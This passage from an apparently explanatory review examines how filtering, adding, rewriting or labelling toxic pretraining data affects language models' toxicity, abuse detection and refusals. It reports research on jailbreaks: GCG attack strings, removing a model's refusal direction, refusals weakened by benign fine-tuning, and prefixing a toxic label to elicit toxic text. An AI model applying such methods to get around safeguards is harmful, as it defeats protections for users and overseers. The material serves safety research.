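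The inverse filter gave the best identification scores of any toxicity filter, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it for models that have to recognize abuse. This makes sense for a moderation tool because nobody reads text it generates. They also suggest that developers in general prioritize identification during pretraining and deal with toxic output later. That approach depends on post-training suppressing toxic output reliably, and the experiments on GPT-2's toxic neurons give some reason to doubt that it does.

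The reason the inverse filter improved question answering is less obvious. The least toxic 8 percent of web pages may include many product listings and a lot of standard legal text, from which a model learns little. Longpre and colleagues did find that their classifier gave lower quality scores to documents with low toxicity scores than to those with high ones. If this explains the improvement, the model benefited from the removal of uninformative pages, and adding more abusive text would not have helped.

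### How much of this is noise

The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between identical runs. Their appendix gives some indication of this variation, since it contains two differing sets of results for unfiltered C4. The scores are 91.2 and 93.1 on one collection of offensive text, and 89.0 and 87.4 on part of DynaHate. The share of toxic responses to the prompts about gender, race and religion is 3.9 percent in one set and 3.4 percent in the other.

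A change of one or two points on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence, and the 0.2 percent improvement at the mildest threshold is probably noise. The overall trend is more convincing, because question answering got worse at every step from the mildest filter to the strictest.

### Quality filters and toxic books

One might expect a filter that favors well-written text to make a model politer. In this experiment it didn't.

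| Version of C4 | Text kept | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse quality filter | 73 percent | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Threshold 0.975 | 91 percent | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 84 percent | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 73 percent | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 46 percent | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |

All four ordinary quality filters improved question answering and raised toxic generation. (Longpre and colleagues write in one caption that quality filtering made models worse at identifying toxicity, but their own figures show an improvement for three of the four.)

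Longpre and colleagues found little difference in profanity, toxicity or sexual content between documents with high and low quality scores. Luccioni and Viviano had found a similar result for hate speech, but not for pornography.

Among the sources in the Pile, books had the longest documents and the most profane, toxic and sexual content, but they also scored high on quality. A crime novel, for example, can be carefully edited and still have characters who threaten each other on every page, so a toxicity filter may remove the whole book even though a quality filter would keep it.

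This can't be the full explanation, because the inverse quality filter, which removed the text most like Wikipedia and books, also raised toxic generation. Longpre and colleagues concluded that a single quality score doesn't capture everything that matters. Chance could also explain the increases, because all five filtered models were compared with the same unfiltered model. If that model's output happened to look unusually clean, every filter would seem to increase toxicity. When the filtered models are compared with the other set of baseline results in the appendix, the increases for the four ordinary filters shrink from 7–11 percent to about 3–6 percent. There is good evidence that quality filters don't reduce toxic generation, but weaker evidence that they increase it.

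### Removing books or web text from the Pile

The researchers also removed nine groups of sources from the Pile, one at a time. The table shows five of them.

| Source removed | Text kept | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 93 percent | −2.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 93 percent | −1.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Common Crawl pages | 73 percent | −4.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
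| Wikipedia | 98 percent | −0.3 | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 81 percent | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

Removing books or either kind of web text made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognizing toxicity and answering questions. Longpre and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since the most useful sources are also the most toxic, but they still advise developers to collect more books and varied web text.

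Removing an entire source is a clumsy way to reduce toxicity, however. Deleting the 2.6 percent of the Pile that scored above 0.9 for toxicity reduced toxic generation by 9.2 percent, more than deleting all the books did. The differences between sources are also uncertain, because the two sets of baseline results for C4 differ by about 5 percent on the same combined measure, nearly as much as the effect of removing books.

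### Toxic text or missing text?

Longpre and colleagues concede that the toxicity filters may have hurt question answering simply by shrinking the corpus. They could have checked this by deleting the same amount of text at random and training another model, but they didn't.

Other results suggest that the effect of filtering depends on which text is removed as well as how much. The strictest quality filter removed 54 percent of C4, more than any toxicity filter did, and question answering still improved slightly. Removing code and mathematics cut the Pile by almost a fifth and barely affected performance. A toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.3 probably also deletes war reporting, sex education and many novels, and losing those subjects may harm a model more than losing the swearing.

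In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) kept the dataset the same size by replacing toxic text with clean text, so that they could fairly compare filtering with their own detoxification method. They trained four models of 160 million to about a billion parameters on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, then trained new copies on the cleaned version. Toxicity probability fell by 40 to 46 percent, as measured by the same classifier used for the filtering. A different classifier, for implicit toxicity such as stereotypes, measured a 27 percent fall for the one model with published results in the main comparison.

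The models predicted non-toxic text very slightly better than before, and their accuracy on the LAMBADA test fell by only 1.0 to 1.8 points. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter, which deleted 78 percent of the corpus, had lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 15 points. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that much of the damage from very strict filters comes from losing so much text.

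The most direct control comes from Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. BabyLMs are small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has come across. The corpus includes children's books, film subtitles and speech to children, but classifiers still labeled 3.39 percent of its sentences toxic or hateful. (The researchers checked 200 of these sentences and agreed about the vast majority.)

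One model was trained without the toxic sentences and another without an equal number of non-toxic ones, both for the same number of steps. Performance on tests of grammar and basic knowledge fell slightly, and by the same amount, in both models. Removing the toxic sentences significantly reduced bias, measured by how often a model scores a stereotyped sentence above its opposite. Removing the non-toxic sentences did not reduce it as much. In this experiment, the lost performance seems to come from having less text, and the reduction in bias from removing the toxic part.

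This is a well-designed control, but it can't answer the question for Longpre and colleagues' experiment. They deleted up to 39 percent of a web corpus, more than ten times the share that Trhlik and colleagues removed, and filtering at that level removes whole subjects. The BabyLMs also learn by filling in missing words, as BERT does, so they weren't tested on continuing toxic prompts. A grammar test also can't show whether a model has become worse at recognizing abuse. Trhlik and colleagues repeated one of their other experiments with several random starting points, but they don't report doing so for this one. They recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods and then confirming those methods on larger models.

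### A dose-response experiment with images

A stricter toxicity threshold reduces both the amount of toxic text and the size of the corpus. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, separated these effects in an image generator by varying the share of unsafe pictures in about 8 million training images. On a test in which nine-tenths of the prompts were meant to elicit unsafe pictures, models trained with 0, 1.2, 5 and 9.6 percent unsafe images produced 16.6, 20.6, 25.5 and 26.4 percent unsafe pictures. On harmless prompts, the rate stayed around 1 percent for every model. When the researchers put the 96,000 unsafe images from the 1.2 percent corpus into a corpus of 1 million, the output was 26.2 percent unsafe, so the proportion mattered more than the number. The effect also varied by type of harm. Nudity and sexual content followed the training data closely, while hate and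 self-harm showed no clear trend. Weapons made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe images in the original corpus, but pictures flagged for weapons or drugs rose by less than one percentage point between the cleanest and dirtiest corpora. Filters may therefore work best against harms that a model has to see in order to depict, although it's unclear whether anything similar holds for text.

### From 1.5 billion parameters to today's models

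Each of the 28 models took about 1.7 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, by a standard rule of thumb (6 × parameters × training tokens). *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest pretraining runs, about 300,000 times as many. A result from the small models could easily change at that scale.

Mohri and colleagues found that the benefit of quality filtering changes with model size. They trained models of different sizes on random samples of Common Crawl, with and without common filters for language, repetition and quality. On a sample of 670 million tokens, their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without them. But with 330 million parameters or more, and enough passes over the data, the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss. Even adding documents with their words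 in random order eventually helped. They attribute this to large models having enough capacity to learn from bad text without it interfering with what they learn from the rest.

For the whole of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered text will beat training on text cleaned with one common set of filters once compute reaches around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs they cite, so quality filters should remain useful for now. But the gains that Longpre and colleagues got from quality filtering may shrink as models grow, and discarding text may hurt the models more. Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict text and didn't test for toxic output. A model that can train on abusive pages without getting worse at predicting text may also become very good at imitating those pages.

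There is less evidence on whether toxicity filters keep working in larger models. In Coalson and colleagues' experiment, the reduction in toxicity probability fell from 46 percent at 160 million parameters to 40 percent at 1 billion. Friedrich and colleagues found little change when they tripled the size of their image model. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied medical text rather than toxic content in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and found that removing it became more effective as models grew across a hundredfold range of sizes. The models in all of these experiments were much smaller than current leading models.

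Much more text is also available now. If a filter removed 24 percent of FineWeb, more than 11 trillion tokens would remain, about 60 times what each of Longpre and colleagues' models was trained on. Filtering is therefore less likely to hurt a modern model by leaving too little English text overall, but it could still nearly eliminate a subject or dialect that was already rare.

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic generation in base models, so those results are harder to apply to chatbots, which have gone through post-training. The identification results are somewhat more likely to hold after post-training, since the differences between models remained after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on examples of abuse. But the researchers didn't test models given only a written instruction, which is how people often use large models to moderate content today. It is plausible that stricter toxicity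 filters would also reduce toxic writing and weaken the recognition of abuse in larger base models, as they did in this experiment. But the percentages shouldn't be used to predict what a filter would do to a current chatbot.

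## Adding 4chan posts to the training data

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering made models worse at recognizing toxicity, and suggested that developers deal with toxic output after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, to the training text of small models, on the theory that post-training would then suppress toxicity more easily. It did with some methods, but the gain depended a lot on the method and the test.

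### Why exposure might help

Lee and colleagues had shown that preference training left GPT-2's toxic neurons almost unchanged but taught the model to avoid activating them. Li and colleagues reasoned that if post-training can't erase a model's representation of toxicity, it may be better to make that representation more distinct, so that developers can suppress it without disturbing anything else.

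A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, or points in a space with many dimensions. A concept often corresponds to a direction in this space. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a model has seen little toxic text, and its direction for toxicity lies close to its direction for informal speech. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then also make it stiff and formal. Li and colleagues hypothesize that rare concepts overlap with others more than common ones do, so suppressing them does more damage.

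Their measure of this sharing is entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, written as an arrow of length one, its entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between it and any other concept's direction:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another one. If two directions have an overlap of 0.8, moving the model's state 10 units along one also moves it 8 units along the other. The measure uses the absolute value because two opposite directions are as hard to separate as two identical ones.

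Some entanglement is unavoidable. When N directions share M dimensions and N is larger than M, the largest entanglement must be at least:

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

This is because the squared overlaps between all the arrows, including each arrow's overlap with itself, add up to at least N²/M. In Li and colleagues' toy example, N is 12 and M is 4, so the total is at least 36. The arrows' overlaps with themselves contribute 12, which leaves at least 24 for the 132 ordered pairs of different arrows, an average of at least 0.18 per pair. The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average, so the largest overlap is at least the square root of that average, or about 0.43.

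The toy example is a tiny language model with four internal dimensions. Li and colleagues trained it on three repeating patterns over four symbols, which make 12 distinct sequences, and treated each sequence as a feature. They made one pattern rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained ten models on each mixture. As the rare pattern became more common, the entanglement of its features fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8. That is well above the minimum of 0.43, but no model could have reached the minimum here because it requires perfectly even spacing. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), such spacing is possible for only about M²/2 directions in M dimensions, or eight in this case.

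The toy model doesn't account for the tendency of concepts to occur together in real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small models to encode which words are present in passages of internet text. They found that overlap between related features can be useful, because features that are active together reinforce each other. High entanglement is therefore not always a problem. For example, if the direction for insults overlaps with the one for swearing, a single intervention might suppress both.

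### Mixing 4chan into C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues needed text that was as toxic as possible. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, had collected 134.5 million posts from "Politically Incorrect", a board on the anonymous forum 4chan with very little moderation. The posts run from June 2016 to November 2019. (*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a sample of the same posts to test rewriting toxic text instead of adding it raw.)

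Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus 4chan posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points. Keeping the amount of C4 constant avoids a problem with many filtering experiments, where the filtered model also has less text to learn from, but it meant that the models with more 4chan data trained on more text overall.

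Adding 4chan posts did little harm to general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 percent, was 31.2 percent without 4chan data, 32.8 percent with a 20 percent share and 31.4 percent with a 25 percent share. The models also got better at labeling toxic statements from ToxiGen, in line with Longpre and colleagues' results.

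To see whether the models had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's internal numbers. They trained one for each of the model's 384 attention heads (24 layers of 16), the components that move information between positions in the text. The average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate with 25 percent 4chan data than with none. But the model with 4chan data also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, and these are the heads that matter for the next step.

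However, probe accuracy shows only how easily toxic and harmless text can be told apart. It doesn't measure entanglement, the overlap between the toxicity direction and the directions of other concepts. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model, so its role in the larger models remains a conjecture. The toy model also has much less room to keep concepts separate. If Olmo's 1,024 internal dimensions divide equally among the 16 heads, each head has 64, and the minimum entanglement for a very large number of concepts is only about 0.125.

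### Steering the models away from toxicity

Li and colleagues' main method for reducing toxicity was inference-time intervention, a form of steering that changes the model's internal state as it generates text but doesn't change its weights. The researchers first find the attention heads where a probe best separates toxic from harmless text. The probe also gives a direction for toxicity in each head. Then, at every token, they shift the output of those heads a fixed distance in the harmless direction. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at weak (4), medium (8) and strong (12) settings.

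They also tried a written instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and preference training with DPO. They then had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and used the Perspective API to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. To measure how much each method worsened the model's predictions of ordinary web text, they calculated its loss on that text.

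| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
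| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model on both tests, as expected from the earlier experiments. But after every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment.

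Comparing the models at the same steering strength is misleading, however, because the same strength did more damage to the model trained with 4chan data. Medium steering raised that model's loss by 0.23, so it typically gave the correct next token about 21 percent less probability. The clean model's loss rose by 0.12, which corresponds to about 11 percent less probability. If the toxicity direction were less entangled in the 4chan model, one might have expected its loss to rise less than the clean model's. Steering may have had a larger effect on the 4chan model in practice, so it is fairer to compare the models when they have lost about the same amount of general ability.

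The 4chan model keeps its advantage on ToxiGen in that comparison. At a loss of about 2.64, the clean model scored 36.3 and the 4chan model 16.3. At a loss between 2.85 and 2.88, the scores were 19.8 and 8.2. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model's advantage was smaller at the lower loss, where the clean model scored 24.8 and the 4chan model 20.1. At the higher loss, the clean model did slightly better, with 13.3 against 14.3. The researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen, so if they also took the steering directions from those probes, the method may have suited that test unusually well.

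The DPO result is more persuasive in some ways. It doesn't rely on steering, the two models ended up with almost the same loss, and the 4chan model was much less toxic on both tests. The preference data was also general rather than designed to reduce toxicity. With supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model ended up only about two points less toxic than the clean model. Its ToxiGen score fell by 12 points, against two for the clean model, but most of that drop only offset the toxicity that the 4chan posts had added.

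### Why more than 10 percent stopped helping

The toxicity of the steered models fell as the 4chan share rose to 10 percent, then began to rise but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues call 10 percent a sweet spot for models of this size and advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15 percent (26.9) and rose to 29.3 at 20 percent.

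The researchers did not test an explanation for the reversal, but two competing effects could plausibly account for it. Untreated models became more toxic with each increase in 4chan data up to 20 percent, so steering had more toxicity to suppress. Meanwhile, the benefit of a clearer representation probably shrank. In the toy experiment, entanglement stopped falling once the rare pattern was about as common as the others. Past that point, more toxic text would make the model more toxic without making the toxicity easier to suppress.

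Another possibility is that a model trained on a lot of 4chan distinguishes many kinds of abuse, each with its own direction, so steering each head in a single direction misses some of them. The probe results don't establish which explanation is right because they compare only the models with 0 and 25 percent 4chan. Good probes aren't enough to make steering work best, since the 25 percent model had better probes than the clean one but more 4chan than the best mixture for steering.

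### One forum and one classifier

Besides being toxic, the 4chan posts differ from C4 in being short, full of slang, heavily focused on politics, and often replies to other posts. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on C4 plus an equal amount of text from a politer forum, so some of the benefit could come from exposure to informal argument. The experiment also doesn't show how keeping the toxic text in an ordinary web crawl would affect a model, because that text is more varied than one message board and includes pornography, health disinformation and drug guides.

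Only the Perspective API scored the models' writing. Welbl and colleagues' human raters had disagreed with it most about high-scoring text from heavily detoxified models, so very low scores may not mean much. Papasavva and colleagues also note that 4chan posts contain a lot of coded language. A model steered away from obvious slurs might switch to coded ones that the classifier doesn't recognize. Human raters who knew the slang could have checked for this.

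Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a method that uses access to a model's internals to search for strings of text that make it comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack worked on 80 percent of requests to the clean model and 82 percent of those to the 4chan model. With strong steering, the figures were 46 and 38.5 percent. They used only 200 requests, so the difference amounts to 92 successes against 77. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points:

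√(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.385 × 0.615/200) ≈ 0.049

The gap of 7.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's predictions far more than the clean model's, so the 4chan model may have failed to write some harmful answers because it was worse at writing in general.

Even if the results hold up, a company that releases its model's weights would have to consider how the model behaves without steering, because anyone who downloads it can turn the steering off. The model trained with 4chan data is more toxic than the one trained without it when neither is steered.

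### Common concepts and clear directions

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly, but other researchers have studied whether frequent concepts get clearer directions and whether clearer directions are easier to steer, the two steps in Li and colleagues' argument.

The best evidence for the first step comes from a study of facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) took 25 kinds of facts, such as countries and their capitals, and counted how often each pair of names appeared together in the training text. They then tested whether a single simple (linear) operation could stand in for the model's own step from one name to the other. Their main score, how often they could use this operation to change the model's answer to one they had chosen, correlated strongly with how often the pairs appeared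 together (r = 0.82). A model can evidently know something without having a simple direction for it. For stars and their constellations, which appeared together only about 21 times on average, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model answered 84 percent of questions correctly, but the edits worked only 44 percent of the time.

The operations became reliable once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 times in a 1-billion-parameter one, regardless of the stage of training. If toxicity works the same way, the amount of toxic text matters more than its share of the corpus. Li and colleagues' 10 percent mixture contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan, while FineWeb may contain nearly 600 billion tokens of toxic pages. A developer with a corpus that size would probably have enough examples already, and adding 4chan might only make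 the base model more toxic. But this is a guess, since Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations, and toxicity is a much vaguer concept than a capital city.

Longer training might also reduce the need for 4chan. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested steering towards anger on saved versions of one model. Steering had no noticeable effect until about 68 percent of the way through training, although the model could already write angrily when asked. It began to work as anger became easier to separate from other concepts inside the model. In the 4chan experiments, Li and colleagues trained their models on about 20 billion tokens, which is very few by current standards, so their clean model might have developed a usable toxicity direction with longer training.

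Evidence for the second step is mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between how directly a model represents a concept and how well steering works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link across 36 datasets. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between steering quality and the distance between positive and negative examples. The studies used different measures, and distance alone can be misleading, because two widely spread groups of points can overlap even when their centers are far apart.

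*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) found that the frequency of a concept's words didn't predict how well steering worked. It examined models that send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, and steered them by changing which subnetworks handled the text. Religion was the easiest concept to promote. Li and colleagues used a different kind of steering, but this result suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation.

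### Harmful text and training to refuse

Rathi and Radford's work on medical text comes closest to testing the broader argument that models need exposure to a subject before they can learn to avoid it. They trained models of 1.8 billion parameters to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. A model pretrained on text with medical words replaced by a placeholder refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. But a model pretrained with whole medical documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

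Rathi and Radford argue that the first of these results only appears to contradict Li and colleagues, because their own model just had to notice unfamiliar words. Toxic writing mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so a model can't recognize it that way. In support, they found that filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model's need for exposure may therefore depend on how fine a distinction it has to make.

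In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied how later training weakens a model's refusals. They trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then gave them identical post-training. One copy was trained on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them, and another on ordinary web pages. After supervised fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on general preference data then cut the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the harmful-scenario copy. A copy trained on general discussions of how AI should behave gained little or no protection against this drop, which suggests that concrete examples of harm were important.

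However, the harmful examples came with critiques, which 4chan posts don't. The examples also had to come last, and the benefit almost disappeared when they made up a tiny fraction of all the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues found that extra stories about badly behaved AI led to a better model after post-training. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' result, but the stories weren't toxic by Jigsaw's definition either.

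A clearer representation of harm could also help an attacker. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text with added comments that judged the text against a set of values. These models resisted harmful requests better than ordinary models did. But when the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusal, all the models became vulnerable, and those trained with the comments lost the most resistance. Minder and colleagues suggest that training a model to represent harm more sharply may make that representation easier to find and manipulate. The same could be true of a model trained on 4chan, because anyone who can steer it away from toxicity can also steer it towards toxicity.

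## Rewriting and labelling harmful text instead of deleting it

Li and colleagues left their 4chan posts unchanged. A developer can also rewrite harmful pages so that they explain the harm, or keep the pages and attach a warning label. Maini and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and DatologyAI, combined both methods in SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. SafeLM resisted harmful requests far better than a model trained on the raw pages, but the experiment does not establish which parts of the method caused the improvement.

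### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

SafeLM's web text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages that a classifier had picked out as educational, so it was already milder than an ordinary crawl. Each page gets the highest score whose description it fits.

| Score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children |
| 1 | Mild swearing, a casual mention of alcohol |
| 2 | Minor personal insults, medical advice without a disclaimer, a passing mention of religion or politics |
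| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sex, a brief mention of self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, detailed advice that could lead to harm |
| 5 | Violent threats, instructions for crimes, somebody's private details |

The scale is closer to an age rating than to a measure of danger. A passing mention of somebody's religion scores higher than "damn". The scale also has no separate class for topical text, which discusses a harmful subject, so a careful history of a massacre and a crude stereotype could both score 3.

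Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of pages. For the rest, they used two cheaper classifiers and took the higher score. On pages set aside for testing, this method caught 95 percent of those that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more, compared with 10 percent for a version of Llama Guard and 3 percent for a profanity checker. It also raised more false alarms on pages that should have scored 0. Some models that the researchers tried and rejected were much worse. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to a student's page about motorized sunglasses, with the explanation "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

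### From harmful page to lesson

Llama 3.1 8B, which was not chosen for scoring, rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 as material for middle-school pupils, in a random format such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between parent and child. Its instructions were to keep all the main ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence harmless even out of context. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

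Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues. One speaker asks for something harmful based on the page, and the other politely declines, explains why and may suggest an alternative. Llama then turned the dialogues into moral-education texts, which make the same ethical point in the style of an educational website.

One published example starts with a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes three Black victims, one lying on the ground and the others still hanging, and adds that Americans often bought such postcards as souvenirs. The rest of the page is an image count and an invitation to leave a comment. Maini and colleagues don't give the page's score, but a 3 would be consistent with their scale.

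In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old postcard of people hanging from trees. The parent calls it a painful part of the country's history and connects it with racism and "a lack of understanding and respect" for people who are different. The rewrite improves on the original by removing the comment form. But the printed excerpt omits the place and date (Duluth, 1920), the souvenir trade and the fact that the victims were Black, and it adds trees that aren't in the original caption. A model trained only on this version would learn that lynching was terrible, but not that people bought pictures of it.

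If the photograph had appeared on a white supremacist's page with a caption celebrating the killings, the page would probably have scored 4 or 5. In the refusal dialogue, a user might ask for a similar caption, and the assistant might decline because the caption would glorify murder. The moral-education text could be a short article on why people shouldn't share images of racist violence for fun.

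### Labels for toxic text

CTRL used labels before SafeLM did, to indicate what kind of source the model should imitate. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) used labels for toxicity in a method called conditional training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues split documents from the Pile into sentences, scored each one with a toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on the score. The model trains on all the sentences, but starts from the "good" marker when it generates text.

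In the invented corpus, "people like you are" leads into an insult 30 times out of 100. If the classifier marks all 30 insulting sentences as bad, none of them follows the good marker, and training pushes the probability of an insult after that marker towards zero. If the classifier misses six, then 6 of the 76 sentences marked good are insulting, and the model learns to produce an insult after the good marker about 8 percent of the time.

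Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training on models with 124 million parameters. The average toxicity score of passages written without a prompt fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, but it lowered accuracy on the LAMBADA test, whereas conditional training slightly raised it. Adding the toxicity markers only for the last half or the last tenth of training reduced toxicity less. However, the same classifier marked the text and graded the output. When the researchers used another model to search for prompts that drew out toxic replies, it was still finding prompts that drew out worse replies after ten rounds.

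In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) added plain-English labels, such as "This is a non-toxic post.", to the pretraining data of models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. They labeled 90 percent of the passages that scored at least 0.5 on the Perspective API and 90 percent of those that scored below 0.1, and left the rest unlabeled. With the non-toxic label in front of each prompt, toxicity probability fell by an average of 61 percent across their four main models. Replacing the toxic passages with harmless ones reduced it by only 17 percent. The models trained on labeled text improved much less when the prompt didn't start with the label.

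Longpre and colleagues found that filters make models worse at recognising abuse. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced toxic passages with harmless ones, their models got 2.5 percent better at detecting offensive text, but when they deleted toxic documents without replacing them, detection got 8 percent worse. Missing text may therefore explain part of the damage from filtering. However, the deletion removed only 2.5 percent of documents, so a drop that large may be partly noise.

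Google reported using similar markers for its PaLM 2 model but, according to *Dolma* (2024), gave too little detail about the method. Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that anyone who knows the toxic label can put it in front of a prompt to get toxic text.

SafeLM's label is a warning tag that appears only in text the classifiers scored as unsafe. Maini and colleagues inserted the tag at random places in the text, rather than at the front, in a quantity equal to 5 percent of the text's length. The Duluth page would have contained about five. The model is trained to predict the tag like any other token, so it learns to predict it in the middle of harmful text.

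A decoding method called Safe Beam Search uses this expectation. The model keeps several candidate texts as it writes and extends each by one token in several ways. For each extension, it calculates the probability that the tag would come next, then drops the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities. Of the rest, it keeps the ones that are likeliest as text. An invented example, with two places to fill, continues "The best way to deal with a noisy neighbor is to":

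| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| threaten | 0.35 | 0.20 | Dropped |
| talk | 0.30 | 0.01 | Kept |
| ignore | 0.15 | 0.02 | Kept |
| poison | 0.05 | 0.40 | Dropped |

The method always drops half of the candidates, whatever their probabilities are, so it discards good text when every candidate is harmless and keeps the least suspicious half when every candidate is harmful.

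### Attack success after a course of mathematics

After pretraining, all the models went through instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, and they then refused most harmful requests. Maini and colleagues next fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken a model's refusals, and the attack success rate nearly quadrupled for the model pretrained on raw data. The table gives each model's attack success rate after the GSM8K fine-tuning and, where Maini and colleagues report it, the average score on nine ordinary benchmarks.

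| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8 percent | 42.8 percent |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8 percent | 42.7 percent |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6 percent | 43.5 percent |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1 percent | – |
| With moral-education texts added | 20.0 percent | 42.9 percent |
| With tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8.4 percent | – |

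In Maini and colleagues' figures, moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points and the refusals lowered it by 8.5, although they write that moral education brought the largest gain. The order also matters because each step builds on the ones before. Moral education might have lowered the rate more if it had come first, or not at all without the refusals.

The refusal dialogues closely resemble the answers that score well on the test. A model trained on many extra refusals may keep refusing for longer simply because it has seen more examples. The researchers didn't check this by giving the raw-data model an equal number of refusals in post-training.

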